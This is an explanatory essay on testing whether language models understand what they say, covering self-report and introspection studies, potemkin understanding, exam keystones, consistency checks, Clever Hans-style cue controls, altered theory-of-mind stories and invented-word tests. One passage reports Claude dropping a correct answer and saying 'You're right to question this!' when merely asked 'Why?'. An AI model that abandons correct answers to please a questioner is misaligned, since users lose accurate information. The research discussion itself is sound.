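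Training can close the gap. Ferrara found that a model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to detect injections and correctly named "volcano", a concept it hadn't seen in that training. But Singh and colleagues point out that such training may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

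### What a self-report can be evidence of

Defenders of the injection experiments can reply that this was all they claimed. Lindsey describes "functional introspective awareness", calls it highly unreliable and says he isn't addressing whether models have subjective experience. Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an anomaly is introspective access, rather than an alternative to introspection, if the anomaly is inside the model and the report depends on it by an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words.

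This is a fair reply, and Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does. They object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" can suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a system must do to count as introspecting. The gaslight results are still evidence against a claim that these open models recognise injections as injections, but they don't refute the claim that some internal disturbances cause accurate reports.

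Whether models can introspect makes little difference to judging whether they understand. The best introspection experiments show that an internal state helped cause a model's report, which is evidence that the model monitors something about itself. But a model that detects an injected thought about constellations hasn't shown that it knows any astronomy. Failure at introspection isn't evidence against understanding either. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it, and the models in the grammar study got most of the sentences right despite failing at introspection.

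A model's claim to understand a subject could still be useful if it helps predict whether the model's answers are right. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models had some ability to estimate what they know. If a model's answers about tax law are right 95% of the time when it says it is sure and 60% of the time when it says it isn't (invented figures), its statements help a user decide which answers to check. But someone has to mark many of its answers to find this out, and those marks are better evidence of whether it understands tax law than anything it says about itself.

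## Exams written for people

Anyone who wants to mark many of a model's answers can start with existing exams. Developers give their models school exams, medical questions and maths competitions, partly because people already trust these as tests of understanding. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls this practice "fundamentally misleading", which seems too sweeping. But treating a high score as a sign of understanding does assume something about who is taking the exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and tests whether it holds for models.

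### Why a few questions are enough for people

Exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, most of which teachers have seen before. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and will also put an extra syllable in the second line of every haiku they write, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

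The formal version needs four pieces of notation:

- *X* is the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples of it.
- An interpretation *f* is a function that labels every text in *X* as 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid).
- *c* is the one correct interpretation.
- *H* is the set of interpretations that people might have, which contains *c* and all the human misunderstandings.

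A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *H*:

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

In other words, no person can get all the keystone questions right and still have the concept wrong.

In the ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, the first and third lines of a verse rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Suppose people misunderstand it in only two ways. Some confuse it with rhyming couplets (AABB), and others think that only the second and fourth lines have to rhyme. The table shows how each group, and an imaginary model, would label a definition and three verses.

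| Text | Correct | Thinks of couplets | Thinks only lines 2 and 4 rhyme | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lines 1 and 3 rhyme, and so do lines 2 and 4" | valid | not valid | not valid | valid |
| Verse ending sun, tree, run, sea | valid | not valid | valid | valid |
| Verse ending sun, run, tree, sea | not valid | valid | not valid | not valid |
| Verse ending sun, tree, moon, sea | not valid | not valid | valid | valid |

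The definition is a keystone by itself, because anyone who accepts it must have the concept right. The model accepts it too, but then also accepts the last verse, although "sun" and "moon" don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the emptiness behind them. A keystone for people is also valid for models when *L*, the set of interpretations that language models might have, equals *H*. One potemkin shows that a particular keystone isn't valid for models.

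Their real example is odder than the imaginary one. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB scheme, failed to make a verse rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't rhyme. No single *f* describes this, because the model treated the same verse as valid when writing it and invalid when judging it. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be too strong, since people often write bad rhymes and notice afterwards. But a person who noticed would usually fix the rhyme before handing in the poem, while GPT-4o wrote its answer one token at a time and couldn't go back and change it.

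The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test from 2011, was meant to require common sense rather than clues from the wording, but some clues got in. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The test-taker has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Ananya explains in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that a model can also get this right because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. A person could hardly pass by relying on such patterns. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense, a model called RoBERTa still picked the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

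### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task with each concept they had defined correctly:

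- classifying, or saying whether something is an example of the concept;
- generating an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy;
- editing, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so those poems could not have been in it. Economics PhD students wrote the games. For psychology, the researchers collected 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the texts.

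The potemkin rate is the error rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. Across the seven models it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, on which guessing gets half the answers right, so the researchers doubled its error rate to make a score of 1 mean "no better than guessing". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% were wrong. The models made fewer mistakes in classifying than in the other tasks, even though its potemkin rate is the highest.

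Even so, a model that defined a concept correctly got more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about it wrong. This is direct evidence that a good definition is a poor predictor of how these models would use the concept. Results also varied between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%, although each figure comes from only about 32 answers.

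A single definition may be a poor keystone, because many pupils can recite a formula they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, and found only modest gains. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Longer keystones may therefore be better evidence of understanding than this analysis suggests.

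### Models that mark their own answers

Models might make these errors because their idea of a concept is stable but slightly wrong, or because they have no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. The incoherence score is twice the rate of disagreement. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, which means it contradicted itself about 32% of the time.

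They then extended the idea to any subject with exam questions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering subjects from anatomy to law.
2. If it answers correctly, have it write five more questions about the same concept.
3. Have it answer each question, and also write a slightly wrong answer.
4. Show it each answer separately and have it mark the answer right or wrong.

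In one example, Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather are brothers. It correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but then didn't agree with that answer when marking it. Such a disagreement means that the model was wrong at least once, either in answering or in marking. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because the procedure doesn't catch wrong answers that the model marks as right. The result averaged 0.62, which is twice the disagreement rate of about 31%.

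| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence, not just mistaken ideas. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have consistently misunderstood the concepts, or understood them but failed to meet the extra conditions.

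The two measures also disagree. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the most incoherent, yet they have two of the three lowest potemkin rates in the second column, while Gemini 2.0 has a low incoherence score and the highest potemkin rate. If both columns measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The second procedure probably also counts errors that don't come from misunderstanding a concept. For example, a model may understand compound interest but slip in the arithmetic, or it may fail to make its "slightly wrong" answer wrong. The rate is a lower bound on potemkins only if no such errors contribute to it.

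An earlier study that Ananya describes found that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't correctly answer questions about AI-generated text. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, points out that people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it, so an examiner can normally take good writing as a sign of understanding. Good writing was a much weaker sign of understanding in these models.

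### What the missing human scores would add

By definition, a potemkin is an error that no person who passed the keystone would make, so to show that an error is a potemkin, we have to know how people do on the same questions. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure this. They give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some are convincing, but we can't work out from a handful of striking errors what share of the 27.5% people would avoid.

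How often people misapply a concept they can define probably depends on the subject. Few people who can define a haiku would misjudge one after counting the syllables. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert more often about whether a Reddit post shows it. If people who understand the fallacy got 15% of these questions wrong (an invented figure), only a model's errors beyond that rate would need a special explanation.

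The marking can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. A model marked wrong on such a question may understand the physics better than whoever wrote the answer. Error rates on difficult material usually include some errors by the examiners, though this finding doesn't show that the potemkin labels are bad.

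All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, because one clear case of a model passing a keystone while lacking the concept would show that the inference we make about people can fail for a model. GPT-4o's verse comes close to being such a case.

### Naming a belief and predicting what follows

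*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found a bigger gap between stating something and using it. The study gave three small open models short stories with three questions each. For example, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the model is asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or complain, and whether what she did was reasonable. The first question requires naming a mental state, and the others require applying it.

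Llama-3.1-8B named the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Anyone who saw only its overall score of 51.5% would have thought it was mediocre at everything. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The model did considerably worse than that on behaviour, so something biased it towards the wrong answer. It may have predicted what the shopper does from what the reader knows about the mould.

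When the researchers reminded Llama of the character's mental state before asking what she would do, its score rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. With brief extra training on a related question, it reached 69.7%. Llama could already name the mental state almost perfectly, so part of its problem was apparently that it didn't use that information when predicting what she would do.

How to judge a language model that uses a belief only when reminded of it depends on the sense of understanding. In the ability sense, using the belief without a reminder is part of the ability, much as a driver who brakes only when a passenger points out the red light can't really drive. In the model sense, the language model may have represented the belief but failed to use it when predicting behaviour. Saxena and colleagues don't conclude that the language model had the knowledge all along, because a reminder can also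 make a question easier for one that lacks it.

Help that raised one score could lower another. When the researchers showed Llama a worked example instead of a reminder, its score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Someone who understood the shopper's situation better should improve on both. On two other sets of stories, the gap between naming and applying was small, and one model did better at applying. These models are far smaller than the leading ones. The study is good evidence that the gap can exist and that a total score can hide it, but not that large models have it.

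### How many questions would be enough

If a keystone can't stand in for the questions an examiner hasn't asked, one alternative is to ask many more. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, work out how many. They define understanding entirely by answers, as in the ability sense, and say that it always concerns some subject, which they represent as a set of questions with a probability for each. A person or a system understands the subject if two things are true:

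- Its average score over the questions is at least some passing grade, for example 0.7 out of 1.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0, is below some very small limit, for example 0.001.

"I don't know" would score badly as an answer to 1 + 1, but very well as an answer to a famous open problem. The second condition, on absurd answers, is the unusual one, because an ordinary exam lets a candidate make up for an absurd answer with a few brilliant ones. A doctor who diagnoses rare diseases correctly but prescribes bleach once a month would have a good average, yet nobody would say she understands medicine.

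The average is fairly easy to check. If a model scores 0.9 on 100 random questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. Ridiculous answers take far longer to rule out. Suppose that a model gives them at a rate *r*. The chance that *n* random questions produce none is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the examiner needs this chance to be no more than 5% when *r* = 0.001:

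0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A model must answer about 3,000 questions in a row without giving a ridiculous answer. The table gives the highest rate of ridiculous answers that Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method can't rule out with 95% confidence.

| Random questions | No ridiculous answers | Three ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
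| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |

Three lapses raise the number of questions needed from about 3,000 to nearly 10,000. No school exam is nearly this long. A model can answer 10,000 questions in an afternoon, but someone has to judge the answers, which costs $100,000 at $10 each. The examiner would have to pay that again for each new version.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations so that an exam needs fewer questions. If half the questions are about multiplication and a model states a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiner can use all the remaining questions on the other half. By their calculation, each of those questions then counts for as much as two to four of the original ones. Teachers do something similar when they ask pupils to show their working.

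They acknowledge that this assumes the model used the procedure it states and applies it reliably to every question it covers. There is evidence against both assumptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits when it had added in another way, and the models that defined concepts correctly often failed to apply them. An explanation can safely replace further questions only if the examiner can run it, as with a program. Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask for an unambiguous procedure like this, but nobody can write one for interpreting a poem or a friend's silence.

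In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models didn't understand any subject beyond very narrow ones, such as capital cities, because their answers were too often ridiculous. Those models were much weaker than today's. The conclusion also doesn't account for people, who would struggle to keep ridiculous answers below 1 in 1,000 on a long test taken late at night. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that we credit people with understanding despite occasional lapses, but how low the limit should be is still an open question.

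### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for absurd mistakes. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The researchers kept an original question only if a person could solve it without expert knowledge and a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

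The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family. But to earn credit for consistency, a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. By this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The models' errors do not appear to be random. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% right on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster, with many in a few families of questions and none in most of the others, which suggests a weakness with particular kinds of question more than general carelessness.

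The models' main weakness was visual perception, which accounted for 73% of their wrong answers. Giving them more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. A person who needs glasses might also miscount the mugs, and we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't know what a mug is. Most of the errors are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understand the concepts in the questions, although they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the models.

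The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general than on these. The people who checked the questions found them harder than the exam's name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three out of four raters had to get each original question right, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models. Nobody seems to have asked the raters to answer 16 times, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

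Repeating questions reveals differences that you can't see from a single try. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 tasks involving scientific images, three times each. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Even the best model got all three tries right on only 103 tasks.

Rewording a question is a harsher check than repeating it, because a model that has only learned to react to certain words may change its answer. Ananya describes a study in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues paraphrased statements that six models had judged correctly. Someone who sees that "beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face" should also accept "The sweat had built up on his face". On sentences from outside their training data, models changed as many as 58% of their decisions. These were older models,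 but the design is good because the models had already judged the original statements correctly, so a changed answer couldn't be due to a lack of knowledge.

### Whether models should have to make human mistakes

Mancoridis and colleagues write that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. By their own mathematics, this condition, *L* = *H*, is enough to make a keystone valid for models, but it isn't necessary. Suppose a model thinks a haiku has lines of five, seven and six syllables, a mistake that perhaps no person makes. The usual question about the form would still catch it. A keystone works for models as long as every misunderstanding a model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one of the keystone's questions, whether or not people share that misunderstanding.

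Requiring human-like errors therefore tests whether an exam works for a model as it does for people. If the model's errors differ from people's, a pass is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a person, but the model may still understand. Someone who learned chess entirely from books might make mistakes that no club player makes and still understand the game better than most club players.

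Human-like mistakes aren't good evidence of understanding either, because models learn from text in which people make those mistakes. A model that repeats a common misconception about haikus may hold the misconception itself, or it may only be continuing the text as people who hold it would.

Consistency is a fairer demand than human-like error, though people don't fully meet it themselves. On a test of values in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered reworded questions consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. Reversing the order of the options in a question about interest in politics shifted people's choices by 4.4 percentage points, but hardly affected some of the models. Nobody would say that these people don't understand what politics is. People may reasonably waver on matters of opinion, but the result shows that they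 can understand a question without being perfectly consistent, and perfect consistency can also come from a stock answer.

An examiner could instead write keystones for models, based on the mistakes that models make. Humanity's First Exam partly does this by choosing questions that earlier models got wrong. A list of models' mistakes is hard to keep up to date, though. Teachers can use what they know about their pupils' mistakes for decades, because each new class makes much the same ones, but a developer may release a new model within months, and its mistakes may be different.

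## Altered questions, invented languages and restricted training data

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to be able to add, read and tell the date, even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst recounts how he found the explanation by comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers the questioner didn't. To test reading, somebody showed Hans a card that no person present could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

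| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Finding a written word | 100% right (14 tests) | 0% right (12 tests) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of the answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

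Even the horse's mistakes looked intelligent. If the questioner moved their head slightly late, Hans tapped once too often, as if he had miscounted. An examiner who treats sensible-looking mistakes as a sign of understanding would have counted this in Hans's favour.

A century later, Beran complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (2012) that too many animal studies still passed peer review without proper controls for cues.

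A language model may have read the answer to a test question, or one very like it, in training. Pfungst could stop Hans from seeing the examiner by covering the horse's eyes, but nobody can reliably make a trained model temporarily forget what it has read. Researchers can instead change the question so that the familiar answer is wrong, use a language in which hardly anything has been written, or train a new model on less text.

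### Methods from research on babies and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that people who test AI should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, she recommends that researchers follow six principles. They should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in other things, use control experiments to test other explanations, vary the questions, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate what it can do from what it does on the test, and study its failures. She considers the controls perhaps the most important, and says that AI researchers largely neglect them.

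One of her examples is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. A "helper" puppet pushed it up, or a "hinderer" pushed it down. Babies then nearly always reached for the helper, apparently because they liked helpful behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The original team's lead author replied in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024, a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

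Mitchell takes no side on what babies know. She wants AI researchers to test each other's explanations, as the two sides in that debate do. At present, AI researchers often report a score without testing explanations for it.

Her point about what a test-taker can do applies to a model's failures as well as its successes. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months don't know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later researchers argued that the babies do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

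The methods psychologists use with babies don't transfer perfectly to language models. A control published in 2012 works just as well on a baby born today, but a published control may be in the training text of a model's next version.

### Stories about mistaken beliefs

The best-known altered questions concern theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and feel. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved classic theory-of-mind stories about as well as a nine-year-old. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded with small changes to the same stories, including the transparent bag of popcorn with a "chocolate" label. GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the label when she couldn't read (98% probability), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore it (97%), and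 when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself (87%).

In the original story from another of his pairs, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat into a box and leaves too. John comes back, not knowing what has happened. He should think the cat is in the basket, because he left it there and can't see into the box.

In the altered story, John puts the cat *on* the basket and Mark moves it *onto* the box. When John comes back and looks around the room, he should think the cat is on the box, because he can see it there.

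| Story | Answer from recalling the famous story | Answer from tracking what John can see | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat *in* the box | basket | basket | basket (98%) |
| Cat *on* the box, John looks around | basket | box | basket (97%) |

Recall and reasoning lead to the same answer on the original story, so only the altered story can distinguish them. GPT-3.5 answered the altered story as if it had recalled the famous original.

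Ullman argues that a failure like this should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with understanding 99% of multiplication, because it has probably memorised the small sums. This is a good argument against the claim that the machine has a general method that never fails, but people don't have one either. An adult who understands multiplication may well get 213 × 261 wrong in her head. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults also sometimes fail altered theory-of-mind stories, so it is unsettled whether this fragility distinguishes models from people.

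But some of the fragility was clearly unlike ours. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam was pleased because she loved popcorn. When Ullman's text accidentally had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", the model predicted chocolate.

A model's failure on an altered question shows that something is wrong, but it can take several more alterations to find out what. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

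### Changed rules and changed numbers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a task instead of the details of a story. They describe a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub> that turns an input into an answer under conditions *w*. In ordinary arithmetic, *w* includes counting in tens. They kept the task and changed *w*, for example by asking models to add in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten.

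In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, the units add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. The other column gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. Someone who understands carrying can adapt the procedure, but someone who has only memorised base-10 sums will say 83.

A model might also say 83 because it hadn't grasped the instruction. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a much easier question that still depends on the new rule, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (30). Other tasks used chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

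Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks. The models mostly did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on methods that worked only under familiar conditions. This seems fair, but the drop in score shows that practice matters, and it also matters for people who understand arithmetic. Most adults would add more slowly and less accurately in base 9.

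Mitchell and Martha Lewis dealt with this by giving the altered questions to people too. They used puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", where the answer is pqrt. They then supplied a different alphabet. If w came straight after s, for example, the answer would be pqrw. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models tested did substantially worse, so the altered puzzles weren't simply harder for everyone.

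*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made even smaller changes. It turned 100 questions from a popular set of school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The reasoning required stayed the same, but scores varied noticeably from one set of versions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

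For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. For GPT-4o, the difference was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had got into the training data. That is plausible, but all 25 models took the same 100 questions, so their results aren't independent. The numbers in the original questions may also have been slightly easier to work with.

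The researchers also added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, and some scores fell by as much as 65%. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes one of these problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. A solver who assumes they must use every number in a problem will subtract five and answer 185.

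Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. But schoolchildren make the same assumption. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most worked out an age. They probably knew what sheep, goats and captains are, but had learned that a maths problem always has an answer you get by using the numbers.

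These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Mitchell, discusses AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. Models that got a math problem wrong because it included an irrelevant detail about five small kiwis would have been unlikely to make those breakthroughs.

### How reasoning models do

Reasoning models do better on altered stories but still fail some of them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reports a test of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. The researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's, since the models might have learned the originals from his paper. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off.

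On ten of the fourteen questions scored, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 7 out of 10 without it. It scored zero either way on the other four, which came from two stories, one with transparent containers and one that used "on" instead of "in". Every model scored zero on the "on" story, and only GPT-5 got any credit on the one with transparent containers.

In the "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it on to a suitcase while he is out. In its summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and said that Adu would look on the chest. It looks very much as if Claude recognised the famous story and gave its usual answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the change to the story is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that can't easily picture the room would be more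 likely to rely on the story it knows.

The question may also be partly at fault. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left that detail out. In their story, Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened, and the question is where he "will look for" the flower. A person could reasonably take this to mean where he expects it to be, and answer "the chest". The researchers report no human answers, so we can't tell how many people would.

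Their scoring also shows how easily a cue can slip in. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer. They gave it partial credit because they thought it had the ability but didn't use it reliably. It may have had the ability, but people rarely ask "Why?" in that way about an answer they are happy with, and Claude evidently took the question as a hint. Pfungst would also have asked "Why?" after correct answers and counted how often Claude abandoned them.

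De Haan and colleagues also reproduce some scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025, which reveal another problem. Some questions were about characters with false beliefs, and others were about characters with true ones. The table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini did with more or less reasoning effort.

| Effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
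| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini got almost every false-belief question right but most of the true-belief ones wrong, and its average didn't change. It apparently answered more often as if the character were mistaken. It would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only false-belief stories. But the older o1 model got better at true-belief questions with more effort, so this isn't a general effect of reasoning.

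*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for reasoning models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. They did better on one set, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. On the hardest questions, which involved nested beliefs such as what one character thinks another thinks, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% with the least reasoning and 69.3% with the most. Some models improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that these models had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out the answer.

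Gong and colleagues think that too much deliberation harms social reasoning, but some of DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest set may be answers that a length limit cut off. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and the model's errors on that set were concentrated at that length.

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it is recalling a story. In two open models, Sahin and colleagues copied the activity of individual components from one story to another and watched how the answers changed. One group of components signalled that a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. Mostly the same components did this when the story was about an out-of-date photograph, or when a Python program copied a list and then changed the original.

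That is good evidence against the idea that these models simply recite the famous story, because the Python program has no characters. But a general mechanism for noticing that something is out of date can't determine whether John can see the cat. The model has to work that out in some other way, and it has trouble doing so in the altered stories.

### Made-up words and unfamiliar languages

A researcher can make sure a question is new by using invented words. Psychologists have done this with children since 1958, when Jean Berko showed them a drawing of one "wug", then a drawing of two, and found that they could form the plural "wugs". In 2020 OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model used the word in a sensible sentence about an excited little sister.

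A model could use "farduddle" by taking a sentence about jumping and putting the new word in it, because the idea was already familiar. A better test is to invent a word for something that English has no word for. Suppose a "plim" is a present that the giver hopes the recipient will never need to use. A fire extinguisher for your sister's new kitchen is a plim, but a saucepan isn't. A model that can correctly sort a long list of presents into plims and other presents has learned a new concept from its definition, though it still relies on what it has read about fires and saucepans.

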